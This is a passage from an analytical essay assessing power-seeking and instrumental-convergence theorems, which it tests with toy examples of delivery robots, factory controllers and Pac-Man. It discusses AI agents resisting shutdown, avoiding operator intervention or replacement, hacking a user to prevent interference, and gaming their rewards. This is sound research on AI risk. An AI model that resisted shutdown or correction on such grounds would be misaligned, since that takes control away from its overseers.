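The interface may not show which outcomes to distinguish after shutdown. Pac-Man's program displays a game-over screen, but a robot without power receives no observations. Parcels will still be delivered or not, and a goal about parcels can rank those results, just as people who make wills care about what happens after they die. Treating shutdown as a single blank outcome suits an agent whose goals concern only its own future observations. For any other agent, the modeller needs a reason to leave out what happens in the world afterwards.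 If the only reason is that death ends everything for the one who dies, the analogy with familiar agents has moved into the state abstraction.

### What would settle it for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text the model reads next. That text normally includes the model's earlier outputs, so it already contains a log of the agent's actions, at least until the software shortens or summarizes it.

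Ofer gave Turner the simple example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. If the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, the states form a regular tree. Turner was defending the instrumental convergence result, but he agreed that it doesn't hold in a model with these states, because nothing that happens in the world expands or restricts the chatbot's ability to produce text.

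Ofer imagined a richer world, in which the chatbot's reward is the money the customer pays and some message might hack the customer's computer and prevent interference. Turner replied that this is one reward function, and that instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. He added that if the model includes ways to gain resources or to shut the agent off, POWER will change accordingly.

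An agent that runs commands does need this richer model, because the results depend on files and servers that its text doesn't fully describe. Turner thinks his point also holds for environments that the agent sees only in part, but someone still has to decide how finely to describe the hidden part. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) defines two collections of events, one that an external observer can distinguish and a smaller one accessible to the agent. Under certain mathematical conditions, an observer can simplify the dynamics of the world without changing the agent's internal process, so even complete knowledge of that process can be consistent with several descriptions of the world.

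Some of the evidence is easy to get. The source code of the software around the model shows what text the model receives, when a session ends and whether the model can still write after an operator has revoked its access to files. The training setup shows which outcomes the reward could distinguish. If the reward came from automated tests of the finished code, every transcript that led to the same code earned the same reward, whereas a grader who read the transcripts could also reward the steps. The training setup is only indirect evidence about the trained model, since a model need not adopt the reward as its goal.

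Paired choices would give more direct evidence. Researchers could offer the model two options that differ only in the action log, or only in whether an operator will pause the model or delete it, and see whether that difference reliably affects its choices. They could also look for an internal representation of the difference and test whether altering it changes what the model does. A model may represent a distinction that doesn't affect its choices, so finding the representation alone wouldn't justify splitting the state.

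Even in ideal conditions, behaviour gives limited evidence about an agent's environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions and assume a uniform prior over its possible dynamics. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward function conveys exactly n log m bits about the environment. With ten states and two actions, that is 10 bits. Even if the environment were deterministic, describing it fully would take about 66 bits, because each of its 20 state-action pairs could lead to any of ten states. The calculation also assumes that we know the list of states, which is what we are trying to find out for a language-model agent.

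A commenter in the forum discussion *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, which concerns whether capable minds must come to maximize expected utility, argues informally that such agents care about more than their own actions. The commenter's example is Anthropic's training of models on a written constitution, which the commenter says implicitly gives a model a preference for being helpful, harmless and honest in the future as well as now. On this view, caring about the future leads to instrumental convergence unless the model also has other concerns that override it. This is a reasonable hypothesis about which row of the pixel table applies, and the paired choices would test it, but the argument by itself doesn't show how many future outcomes the model tells apart.

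### Re-partitioning a claim

A reader can test any claim of this kind by dividing the states differently and counting again. Take a coding agent whose code currently passes its tests. An operator is about to intervene, and the agent can either accept this or avoid it. If it avoids the intervention, it has two more binary choices, which lead to four new versions of the code, some passing and some failing. If the operator ends the agent's process, the agent does nothing further. If the operator only takes away its access to the files, the agent can still make two binary choices about what to write in the chat. Under independent draws of utility, avoiding the intervention is strictly better for the following shares of goals:

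| What counts as a different outcome | Operator ends the process | Operator removes file access |
|---|---|---|
| The final code | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Whether the code passes its tests | 1/2 (the rest are indifferent) | 1/2 (the rest are indifferent) |
| The full transcript | 4/5 | 1/2 (the rest favour accepting) |

No row has a majority of goals that favour accepting the end of the process, so that part of the claim holds up fairly well. But if goals depend only on the tests, the half that favour avoiding it prefer failing code, so an agent that wants its code to pass has no reason to resist. The claim about file access is weaker, because the majority disappears when goals concern the transcript.

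Splitting shutdown into eight kinds could still reverse the result for ending the process. If the alternatives are the four final versions of the code, avoiding shutdown would then be best for only 4 of every 12 goals. To justify the split, someone would have to show that the agent can choose among the eight kinds and that its goals rank them differently. Anyone who treats the four versions of the code as separate outcomes needs the same evidence for them.

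## Choosing which goals count and how to weigh them

After listing the possible outcomes, the modeller has to choose which goals, expressed as reward functions, can rank them. The class might include every possible assignment of numbers to states, or only those a delivery company might plausibly write. The pairing argument needs the class to be *closed under permutation*, meaning that if it contains a reward function, it also contains every shuffled version of it. To get a probability, the modeller also has to decide how much weight to give each reward function.

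Closure matters because the pairing argument matches each reward function that favours shutdown with a shuffled partner that favours survival, and a partner outside the class can't be counted. When a class isn't closed, Turner and Tadepalli count only the part of each orbit that lies inside it, and they guarantee a majority of n to one only if all n partners lie inside it too.

Suppose Pac-Man's goals assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and the only goals anyone would give him are the two that rank the ghost first and one that ranks the cherry first. Only one of the three goals then favors survival. The theorem doesn't apply here, and so isn't contradicted, because most of the partners are missing from this set of goals.

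### Drawing the rewards independently

A modeller can make all of these choices at once by drawing each state's reward independently from the same probability distribution, which makes the rewards independent and identically distributed (IID). Turner and colleagues do this in their worked examples, including those behind the POWER values of 1/2 and 2/3 given earlier. If each reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the result is the *maximum-entropy* distribution, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over the allowed reward functions.

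With IID rewards, we don't need the technical sense of "most", because the orbit has only one member and a majority of it is an ordinary inequality. In the environment with two rooms, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. This holds for any distribution that stays the same when rewards are shuffled among states, even if the rewards aren't independent, such as one that gives a reward of 1 to a state picked at random and 0 to all the others.

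But IID draws are a strong assumption about goals, and no delivery company's goals fit it. "Identically distributed" means we expect the same reward from a state where the parcel has arrived as from one where it is lying in a canal. "Independent" means learning the reward of one parking space gives us no information about the reward of the space next to it.

### How the orbit seems to avoid the choice

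Turner and colleagues don't have to defend IID rewards, because their main theorems are about whole orbits. The result for going right holds for any starting distribution, even one that puts all its probability on a single reward function, so it seems that nobody has to choose a distribution.

Anyone who treats a result about most goals as a forecast must again choose how to weigh those goals. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that saying something is true of "most" members of an orbit uses the *counting measure*, which defines a set's size as the number of its members. In their discussion, they write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to give an incentive for power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. But they immediately add that we do have prior information, for example that designers try to specify good rewards.

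### A true theorem and a 10% chance of survival

A small example shows how far the count and the probability can come apart. Suppose the delivery robot can end up at Off, Dock or Road, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that its training makes the two orders with Off first much more likely than the rest:

| Off | Dock | Road | Best outcome | Equal weights | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
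| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off | 16.7% | 45% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off | 16.7% | 45% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Dock | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Dock | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Road | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Road | 16.7% | 2.5% |

Four of the six permutations still favour staying on, as the theorem requires. But the probability that staying on is best has dropped from 67% to 10%.

The theorem also covers distributions, so we can apply it to the weights in the last column. Shuffling the three outcomes gives three distributions, in which the favoured outcome is Off, Dock or Road. Staying on is best with probability 10% in the distribution that favours Off and 95% in each of the other two. Two of the three favour staying on, so the theorem holds again, but the robot was trained under the one that favours Off. Treating all three as equally likely gives an average of 67%, the same figure as before, but this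 again relies on assigning equal weights, this time to the distributions.

The weights could also move in the other direction. A company that pays for each delivered parcel might make the four orders that favour staying on more likely than their share of the count. So we can't use the count to judge how likely the behaviour is, but the weighting problem doesn't show that the worry about shutdown is exaggerated.

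### The principle of indifference

The usual reason for equal weights is the *principle of indifference*, under which we should give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour one over another. But the probabilities then depend on how we describe the possibilities. Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle.

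- If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

Each method is indifferent about something, and nothing in the question tells us which one to use.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that because the question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, the answer shouldn't change if we move or rescale the circle. He argued that only 1/2 passes this test. A defender of the theorems can argue similarly that if we know nothing that distinguishes one outcome from another, our probabilities for an agent's goals shouldn't change when we shuffle the outcomes.

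Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this argument for agents that maximize expected utility in finite decision trees. He paraphrases instrumental convergence as the claim that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals will probably pursue a certain means. The randomness represents our ignorance of the agent's goals, so he requires a distribution that is *symmetric*, meaning every assignment of utilities is as likely as each of its shuffled versions, and *regular*, meaning it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. The weights after training in the table above aren't symmetric, so they don't represent ignorance in his sense.

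This seems to be the best reply to the weighting problem. When we know nothing else, we can base our expectations on the count, and anyone who expects something different has to say what they know. But Tarsney says a default tendency is dangerous only if developers can't be confident, before deploying an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it. He thinks it is still unclear whether gaining that confidence will be hard.

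We can test this default with McDermott's trick of renaming things. If we call the robot's outcomes 1, 2 and 3, we have no reason to expect a high utility for outcome 3. But once we learn that outcome 3 is Off and that a company bought the robot to deliver parcels, we know something relevant to its utility. Anyone making a forecast about shutdown has to know which outcome is shutdown, and will usually know something about why people built the system. This is true even of systems that don't exist yet, because people will build them for some purpose.

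In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar point under the name "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A result that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard for them, but he says this needs a separate argument.

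The default can still be useful as a starting point, because we can calculate how much evidence it would take to overturn it. With three outcomes, shutting down becomes the more likely choice once each order with Off first is more than twice as likely as each of the others. With 1,000 permanent alternatives to Off, the factor has to be more than 1,000, but ten design decisions that each double the odds of a goal with Off first would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

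### Are permutations "motivationally inert"?

Thorstad has a more basic objection, which is that facts about permutations are "motivationally inert". Recall his agent in the environment with two rooms, which does best by shutting down because it values shutdown at 3, A and B at 2, C and D at 1, and the rest at 0. If we swap the values of shutdown and D, it does best by going right, and if we swap those of shutdown and A, by going left. (Thorstad speaks of "involutions", which only swap states in pairs, whereas the definition of "most" counts all permutations, but this makes no difference to his argument.)

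The orbit contains 1,680 different ways to assign these eight values to the eight states. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutdown is the only best outcome in 321 of them and ties for best in 149. Avoiding shutdown is better in the remaining 1,210, or 72% of the orbit. Thorstad points out that the original agent will still shut down, because it maximizes its own values, not shuffled versions of them.

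In his 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguishes two ways to understand the majority. The first is as a claim about how one particular agent will behave. The majority is then irrelevant, because the agent's calculation of expected reward already includes any uncertainty it has about its rewards. The second is as a claim about how the agent might have turned out. If its designers or environment had been slightly different, as they easily could have been, it would have learned something like the shuffled rewards. On this view, an agent that wants to shut down is a lucky accident, and if we train many similar agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

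Thorstad thinks the second interpretation is the natural one, but that the model can't support it because it includes no process by which agents acquire values. To show that shuffled values needn't be close to the real ones, he imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He thinks that even with other parents, other genes and another upbringing, he could not easily have valued robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 permutations of these values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

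This shows that a large number of bad permutations doesn't make any of them likely. Turner and colleagues could accept that and still ask what process makes the good values likely. In Thorstad's own case, we know much of the answer because we know how people usually grow up. He adds that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but the example of the old lady can't show it. If the only reason to expect an AI system to acquire values as reliably as a decent person does is that both are intelligent learners, Thorstad is also relying on an analogy with a familiar agent.

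He does offer some evidence about real systems. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. Unlike the example of the old lady, this is evidence about the kind of system in question, but it shows only what the model writes when asked, not which outcomes it would bring about if it had the chance.

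Thorstad also discusses cases where training went wrong. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head. Neither agent ended up with rewards scattered at random over the states of its world. The first seems to have given too much weight to something that accompanied success during training. Shuffled goals that swap features, such as keys and chests, seem more likely to be close to the intended goal than those that swap arbitrary states.

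### Rewards that depend on features

Turner reached a similar conclusion about his own theorems. He wrote that it is unrealistic to assume the utility functions people might specify are closed under permutation, because in practice people reward agents for features they can observe. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, a football program for scoring a touchdown and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Shuffling the rewards of all the states in such a task usually produces an objective that no simple rule could generate.

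Sensible rewards are rare among the shuffled ones. In a Pac-Man level with three dots, each dot is either eaten or not, so there are eight possible final states. If the reward is the number of dots eaten, there are 1,120 ways to shuffle it over those states. Only eight of them give each dot a fixed value of plus or minus one, up to a constant that doesn't affect how the states are ranked. The other 1,112 are like a reward of 3 for eating only the second dot and 0 for eating all three. In a game with a trillion states, practically none of the shuffled rewards would be something a programmer might write.

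But Pac-Man still has a reason to survive in seven of the eight sensible versions, because at least one dot is worth eating and he has to be alive to eat it. Turner therefore looked for a version of the result that applies to *featurized rewards*, which depend only on certain features of a state. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of the features.

He begins with a small grid, where an agent in the middle can go left towards two terminal states or right towards three. If every state has its own independent reward, going right is better for 3/5 of goals. His theorems guaranteed only that at least half of every orbit favours going right. Now suppose the goal depends only on which shape the agent is standing on, with a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right. There are now only three weights to shuffle, and going right is optimal for at least 2/3 of the orderings.

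So two equally ignorant modellers can get 3/5 or 2/3 for the same grid, depending on whether they are indifferent between states or between shapes, which is Bertrand's problem again. The difference can be much larger. Turner points out that some features weaken the tendency. If a goal can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, the count is one to one, even if it was 1,000 to one or more for rewards assigned to individual states.

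The result can also disappear altogether. In another of Turner's grids, the features are the agent's coordinates, x and y. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two sides look like mirror images, so we might expect the theorem to say something about them. But consider what happens when we swap the weights:

| Weight on x | Weight on y | Best reward on the left | Best reward on the right |
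|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

An agent with two negative weights goes left and an agent with two positive weights goes right, and swapping the weights changes neither choice. No swap of the features turns what the agent can get on the left into what it can get on the right, so the pairing argument doesn't apply. To turn one side into the other, we would have to change the signs of the weights, and whether that is reasonable depends on whether anyone would specify both signs.

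Turner gives a sufficient condition for carrying a symmetry over from states to features. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. The grid with shapes meets this condition. Moving the agent from the triangle to the circle and then noting the shape gives "circle", and so does noting "triangle" and then exchanging the two labels. If the condition holds, we can apply the original theorems to the features. But the class of plausible weights must still contain the swapped versions of its members, so the modeller again has to defend closure under these swaps, though for a much smaller class.

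Turner and Tadepalli give an example of this from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Each item has a different positive weight, and the reward depends on what the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can get at most a key, while one who explores further can also get a sword. If some set of weights made a trained agent stay for the key, swapping the weights of key and sword would make it leave, provided it explores well enough to find the sword. The swapped weights are still positive and distinct, so they belong to the same class. It is easier to imagine a designer choosing these weights than choosing most ways of shuffling rewards over every possible screen.

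Turner also imagines training an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed opponent, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are zero, the agent learns nothing. If they are all negative, it learns to get rid of its resources and then has no incentive to avoid losing. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, so it seeks power. This example doesn't require checking whether the shuffled weights are plausible, because every set with a positive weight leads the agent to seek power.

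A commenter questioned the case with negative weights, suggesting that in a game that starts with large stocks, an agent that wants to end up with nothing might first cripple its opponent so that it can spend everything undisturbed. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games and said that we have to look at the particular game before drawing a conclusion. The argument now depends mostly on facts about the game and a judgment about which weights people would choose, and much less on symmetry than the original theorems did.

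### Do the weights come from people?

Weighting permutations equally doesn't produce a set of goals much like people's. Human goals are strongly correlated, and hardly anyone wants to stay in one particular corner of a maze forever. So the goals used in the theorems aren't copied from people.

The comparison with people can still come in later, when someone has to explain why the count should guide our expectations. Painters, politicians and parents want very different things, but nearly all of them want money and good health, partly because people share a biology and most live in economies where money buys almost everything. Their example makes it easy to believe that agents in general have very different goals and still need the same means, but other agents may not share that biology or depend on those economies. If the only reason to spread our weights widely over an AI system's possible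 goals is that people want different things, the analogy has moved into the choice of weights.

People are also evidence in another way, because they choose what to reward machines for. This connection is causal and doesn't depend on machines resembling people. Researchers could collect the reward functions that engineers have used, including faulty ones, and count how many make it optimal to avoid shutdown in a given environment. The share might be higher than under equal weighting, since companies mostly want machines that keep working, or lower if designers routinely reward systems for stopping when told to.

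Even a complete survey would give us weights for rewards, but we want to know which goals the trained systems end up with. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent. They support this with what they call an analogy: if we changed a person's reward circuitry, different activities would be reinforced and the person's priorities would presumably change. They label the passage as speculation, and Thorstad objects that it goes well beyond what they have proved. The argument openly relies here on a comparison with people. Researchers could replace the comparison with an experiment. They could train copies of the same network on rewards with swapped feature weights, then check in unfamiliar environments whether what each copy pursues has changed to match.

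## Choosing the environment: symmetry, shutdown and time horizon

Even if everyone agreed on which goals to count, the pairing argument would work only in an environment where swapping some states turns the smaller set of futures into part of the larger one. Games often allow such swaps because programmers build them from repeated rooms and tiles. A real depot may have one ramp and one unreliable lift, so it is less clear that any swap would work there.

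### Matching every step

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate, so the futures have to match step by step. Suppose the delivery robot is at a gate with two doors, each of which locks behind it:

- Gate → left door → bay 1
- Gate → right door → bay 2 or bay 3

Once the robot enters a bay, it stays there forever. If we swap the two doors and swap bay 1 with bay 2, the future on the left becomes one of the futures on the right. The robot has no other way into either room, so the proposition applies, and going right tends to be optimal however patient the robot is.

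If a corridor with two more states is added between the right door and its bays, the right side still has more bays, but no swap can turn a future that reaches its bay on the second step into one that reaches its bay on the fourth. The conclusion also fails for the goals that give −1 to one place and 0 to all others. Three of these goals favour going left, because a robot that goes right can't avoid the right door or either part of the corridor. Only two favour going right, the ones that penalize the left door or bay 1. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that this proposition needs "hard-to-satisfy".

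### Matching only the long run

Theorem 6.13, which covers only average reward, still applies to the gate with the corridor, because the corridor takes up no share of the robot's time in the long run. To apply it, we only have to swap bay 1 with bay 2. Of the penalties just considered, only the one on bay 1 still matters, and it favours going right.

Turner and colleagues expect this theorem to cover many of the structured environments that reinforcement learning researchers use. For example, if an agent can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes fall into three matching sets, one for each room. But the theorem requires the agent to be indifferent to anything that happens only finitely often. By this standard, a robot that spends a thousand years in the corridor before parking does as well as one that parks immediately.

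Randomness can break even the long-run match. Suppose the robot at the gate can either power down for good or head for one of three bays across a slippery floor. It ends up in the bay it chose with probability 90% and in each of the other two with probability 5%. Powering down always works. No swap can turn a certain outcome into a 90/5/5 split, so the theorem doesn't apply. The goals that penalize a single place now give a different result:

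| Place with a reward of −1 | Better option on a dry floor | Better option on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Staying on | Staying on |
| Bay 1 | Tie | Powering down |
| Bay 2 | Tie | Powering down |
| Bay 3 | Tie | Powering down |

On a dry floor, a robot that only has to keep out of bay 1 can park in bay 2. On a slippery floor, it would still have a 5% chance of sliding into bay 1, which it can avoid by powering down. The number of goals that favor powering down therefore rises from zero to three, while the number that favor staying on remains one.

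### A critic's list of exceptions

Ofer, the forum user who had "unrolled" the states into a tree, also listed kinds of environment where he thought the theorems fail. He complained that readers had to work through about twenty formal definitions to learn which environments the theorems cover.

Ofer's example was a version of Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random. If Pac-Man runs into a nearby ghost, he is certain to end on one particular game-over screen. But the screen also shows where the other ghosts are, so if he escapes, he can't guarantee that he will end on any particular screen. Corollary 6.14, which Turner and colleagues apply to Pac-Man, requires such a guarantee.

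The paper allows random moves, and if both doors at the gate led onto equally slippery floors, the swap would still work. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make Theorem 6.13's requirement hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work. So Ofer is right about cases where shutdown is certain and the alternatives are uncertain. Such cases are probably common outside games.

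Turner replied that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He sketched an argument that, if rewards are uniformly distributed, the probability that an action is optimal should change only gradually as the outcomes change. The slippery floor example supports this. With independent uniform rewards, staying on is best for 75% of goals on a dry floor and about 71% on the slippery one. That share drops to 50% only if the robot's choice of bay has no effect on where it ends up. But the table shows that a majority in every orbit is no longer guaranteed, so the defender again has to say how to weigh the goals.

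The theorems are difficult to apply when two actions lead to some of the same cycles. Ofer said more broadly that they may not apply if the agent can go around in circles, but the paper's own two-room example has cycles, and Theorem 6.13 is about which cycles an agent settles into.

Ofer illustrated this with a one-way street. Suppose it has five parking spaces, the last of which is Off, and the robot can stay in any space or drive on to the next. For a patient robot with independent rewards, each space is equally likely to be the best. At the first space, driving on is therefore optimal for 4/5 of goals, although it lowers the robot's POWER from 5/6 to 4/5. Turner answered that most goals still make it optimal to end up somewhere other than Off, as his theorem implies. He said one can conclude that most goals favour the action with more POWER only if the two actions lead to separate sets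 of cycles, and he agreed that the paper should explain this better.

In an appendix to the paper, Turner and colleagues show that an action leading to less POWER can be optimal for more goals. In their example, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of goals. On the one-way street, the claim about shutdown still holds for a robot in the first space, but for one in the fourth space, Off has an even chance of being best.

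**Reversible actions.** Ofer also said that the theorems don't apply in a state where the agent can take an action and later come back. An example from the forum discussion has four places, which we can call an alcove, a hall, a porch and a garden:

- Alcove ↔ hall → porch → garden

The robot can stay in the hall, the alcove, the porch or the garden. It can reach all four places from the alcove but only two from the porch. If the robot starts in the hall, is patient, and each place is equally likely to be the best, going to the porch is optimal for half of the goals and entering the alcove for only a quarter. Someone who reasons that agents keep their options open might expect the opposite. But a robot whose best place is the garden has no reason to visit the alcove first.

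Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover this choice. The paper's policies always take the same action in the same state, so a robot that enters the alcove from the hall will do so again whenever it returns to the hall, and will never reach the garden. But Ofer's statement is too broad. If a robot can only shut down permanently or drive to a spot where it can stay or turn back, we can swap that spot with Off and all the conditions hold.

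**Loops of different lengths.** Ofer's last exception concerns a loop of a certain length that only one action makes available. Suppose one action puts the robot on a conveyor that carries it back and forth between two stations forever, and the other leads to a hundred bays, each of which it can enter but never leave. No swap turns time split evenly between two stations into a permanent stay in one bay, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. Still, in every orbit, the bays are better for at least as many reward functions as the conveyor is. Whenever the conveyor is better, we can make the bays better by swapping the higher-reward station with a bay, using one bay for the first station and another for the second. The theorems state sufficient conditions, so an environment that violates them may still have the tendency.

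These exceptions all assume that the agent can see the full state, but Turner and Tadepalli accept that the real world is not fully observable. Turner's pixel-flipping agent avoids this problem. If goals can rank whole sequences of pictures in any order, a deterministic environment always has the right symmetries, because we can swap any sequence with any other. But this requires a much larger class of goals than rewards for individual states.

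### Why shutdown is one inescapable state

When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends, with the other ghosts no longer moving and the remaining dots uneaten. A single state that leads nowhere else therefore describes the program accurately. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning similarly represents the end of a task as a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward.

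Turner and colleagues relax part of this convention by letting the reward of the shutdown state vary with the goal. They keep the state inescapable because models of an agent's task often represent shutdown so. How researchers model shutdown doesn't establish what happens after someone switches off a real machine. Thorstad, who proposed Dreamland, observes that the argument relies on representing shutdown as inescapable.

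Suppose a controller runs a factory, and its goal is for the factory to produce as many crates of bolts as possible. It makes 100 crates a day, and its discount factor is γ = 0.99 per day. If it stays on, the discounted total is 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 crates. The owners want to switch it off and install a successor, which will start after two days and make 110 crates a day.

If we model shutdown as Sutton and Barto do, the controller loses all 10,000 crates. But its goal is about the factory's output, and the factory keeps going. The successor's production is worth

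110 × 0.99² / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 10,781 crates,

so the controller does better by letting the owners switch it off. At γ = 0.9, staying on is worth 1,000 crates and the successor's production only 891, because the two idle days now matter more. Here the impatient controller has a reason to resist and the patient one doesn't, the reverse of what the long-run theorem might lead us to expect.

This is only one goal, and the theorems are about most goals. Suppose the controller can set the machines to make bolts, nuts, hinges or springs, while the successor will make only bolts. To keep the count simple, assume the successor starts immediately and works at the same speed. If the modeller gives Off its own independent reward, five outcomes are equally likely to be best, and staying on is best for 80% of goals. If goals depend only on what the factory makes, staying on is strictly better for 75% of goals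 and makes no difference for the other 25%.

Almost as many goals favor resisting as before, but the goal the owners wanted is no longer one of them. A controller that values bolts has no reason to resist, but one that has come to value springs does. So the risk depends on whether training produced the wrong goal, which we can't learn by counting goals.

The best argument for the standard representation is that a controller that is off can no longer influence the world, so the modeller can represent everything that happens afterwards as a single outcome. This argument doesn't depend on shutdown resembling death, but it does require that the controller can't decide in advance what happens after shutdown. If the machines keep their last settings and no successor changes them, the controller can choose any of the four products and then power down. Shutting down then offers the same four products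 as staying on, so no goal that depends only on the product favours staying on. The argument also requires that nobody switches the controller back on. For the delivery robot, a daily restart removed most of the loss from shutdown.

Giving Off its own independent reward also assumes that goals can rank "the factory makes bolts and I am running" differently from "the factory makes bolts and I am off". People often care about this difference because they care about being alive. A controller might too, but if the only reason to think so is that people do, the analogy has moved into the model of shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a cost to an agent, treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

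### How patient is the agent?

Theorem 6.13 assumes the most patient agent possible. To see how much this matters, suppose the delivery robot can power down immediately or drive for ten extra steps, with no reward along the way, to one of three bays where it can stay forever. If the rewards of Off and the bays are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is best with probability ¾ × γ¹⁰:

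| Discount rate per step | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 68% |
| 0.999 | 74% |
| Average reward | 75% |

The long-run result is a good approximation at a discount rate of 0.999 but not at 0.9. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) avoids relying on the limit by comparing shutdown with states that the agent can reach and revisit. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of every such state, so swapping its reward with that of one of those states makes shutdown suboptimal. Which states qualify depends on the discount rate, so a modeller who uses this argument has to specify it.

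The discount rate also means little until we know how long a step lasts. If a controller acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 per action, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.2% as much as an immediate one. That horizon is long for balancing a load but far too short for planning to prevent a shutdown next week.

The discount rate in the training code describes how the training algorithm weighs rewards over time, but the trained system may not weigh outcomes in the same way. Completing a long task also isn't enough evidence that a system compares distant outcomes, since it could finish the task by taking one sensible step after another.

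Researchers could learn more about a system's time horizon by offering it trades. If the factory controller is indifferent between one extra crate today and two extra crates in 70 days, its discount factor is about 0.99 per day. They would need to repeat the test with different delays and goods, and include rewards that arrive after the current session ends or after a planned shutdown. A system that gives up output now for more output later, but only within a session, has a short horizon for the purposes of this argument. Without such tests, a modeller who assumes a long horizon because people and companies plan for decades is relying on another analogy with familiar agents.

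### Checking the symmetry in a real case

Suppose someone claims that most goals would lead the factory controller to avoid shutdown. The argument swaps Off, where the successor makes bolts, with a state in which the controller stays on and makes springs. The table breaks this swap down into features of the factory that the owners can check:

| What the argument assumes | The real feature it stands for | How to observe it |
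|---|---|---|
| The controller can reach springs as surely as Off | The machines reliably make what the controller selects | Select each product many times and record what comes out |
| Only staying on leads to springs | The controller's settings don't survive shutdown | Switch it off under each setting and watch what the factory makes |
| Off is permanent | The owners won't restart the controller | Read the maintenance plan and past restart logs |
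| Goals can rank Off and springs either way round | Training could produce a controller that values springs more than bolts | Train several controllers with different rewards and offer each the same choices |
| Delays hardly matter | The controller gives up output now for more output later | Offer trades with different delays, some of them extending past the shutdown |

If the second test shows that the factory goes on making whatever the controller last selected, the controller can get springs whether or not it stays on. The swap then no longer gives a controller that prefers springs a reason to resist shutdown, even if the other four tests come out as the argument requires.

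## Choosing the decision rule: from optimal agents to retargetable ones

The factory owners' five checks concern the controller's surroundings, values and patience. Even if all five met the argument's requirements, the theorem would describe only what an optimal controller does. To apply it to the controller they have, the owners also need to know its *decision rule*, which is how it gets from goals to choices.

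### What optimality leaves out

To examine the claim that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power, Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a "reasonable formalization" of such agents. The choice makes some sense because more capable agents make fewer mistakes in pursuing their goals, so we might expect them to approach optimal behavior as they improve. It also keeps the proofs short, because the pairing argument depends only on the best total available, not on how an agent finds it.

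But optimality can be very different from intelligence. Suppose the delivery robot faces a door with a six-digit keypad. In the model, one of a million actions opens the door. The optimal policy types the right code at the first attempt, because it is defined as the best of all possible policies, and one of those happens to type that code. A robot that doesn't know the code needs about 500,000 attempts on average, however clever it is. Assuming optimality leaves out a real system's ignorance of its environment, its limits on computation, and any habits it picked up in training.

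### Ngo's objection

AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in a forum discussion with Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He suggested that the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing, which would probably include knowing an enormous amount at birth. Working out what such a human would do doesn't help predict what real people do.

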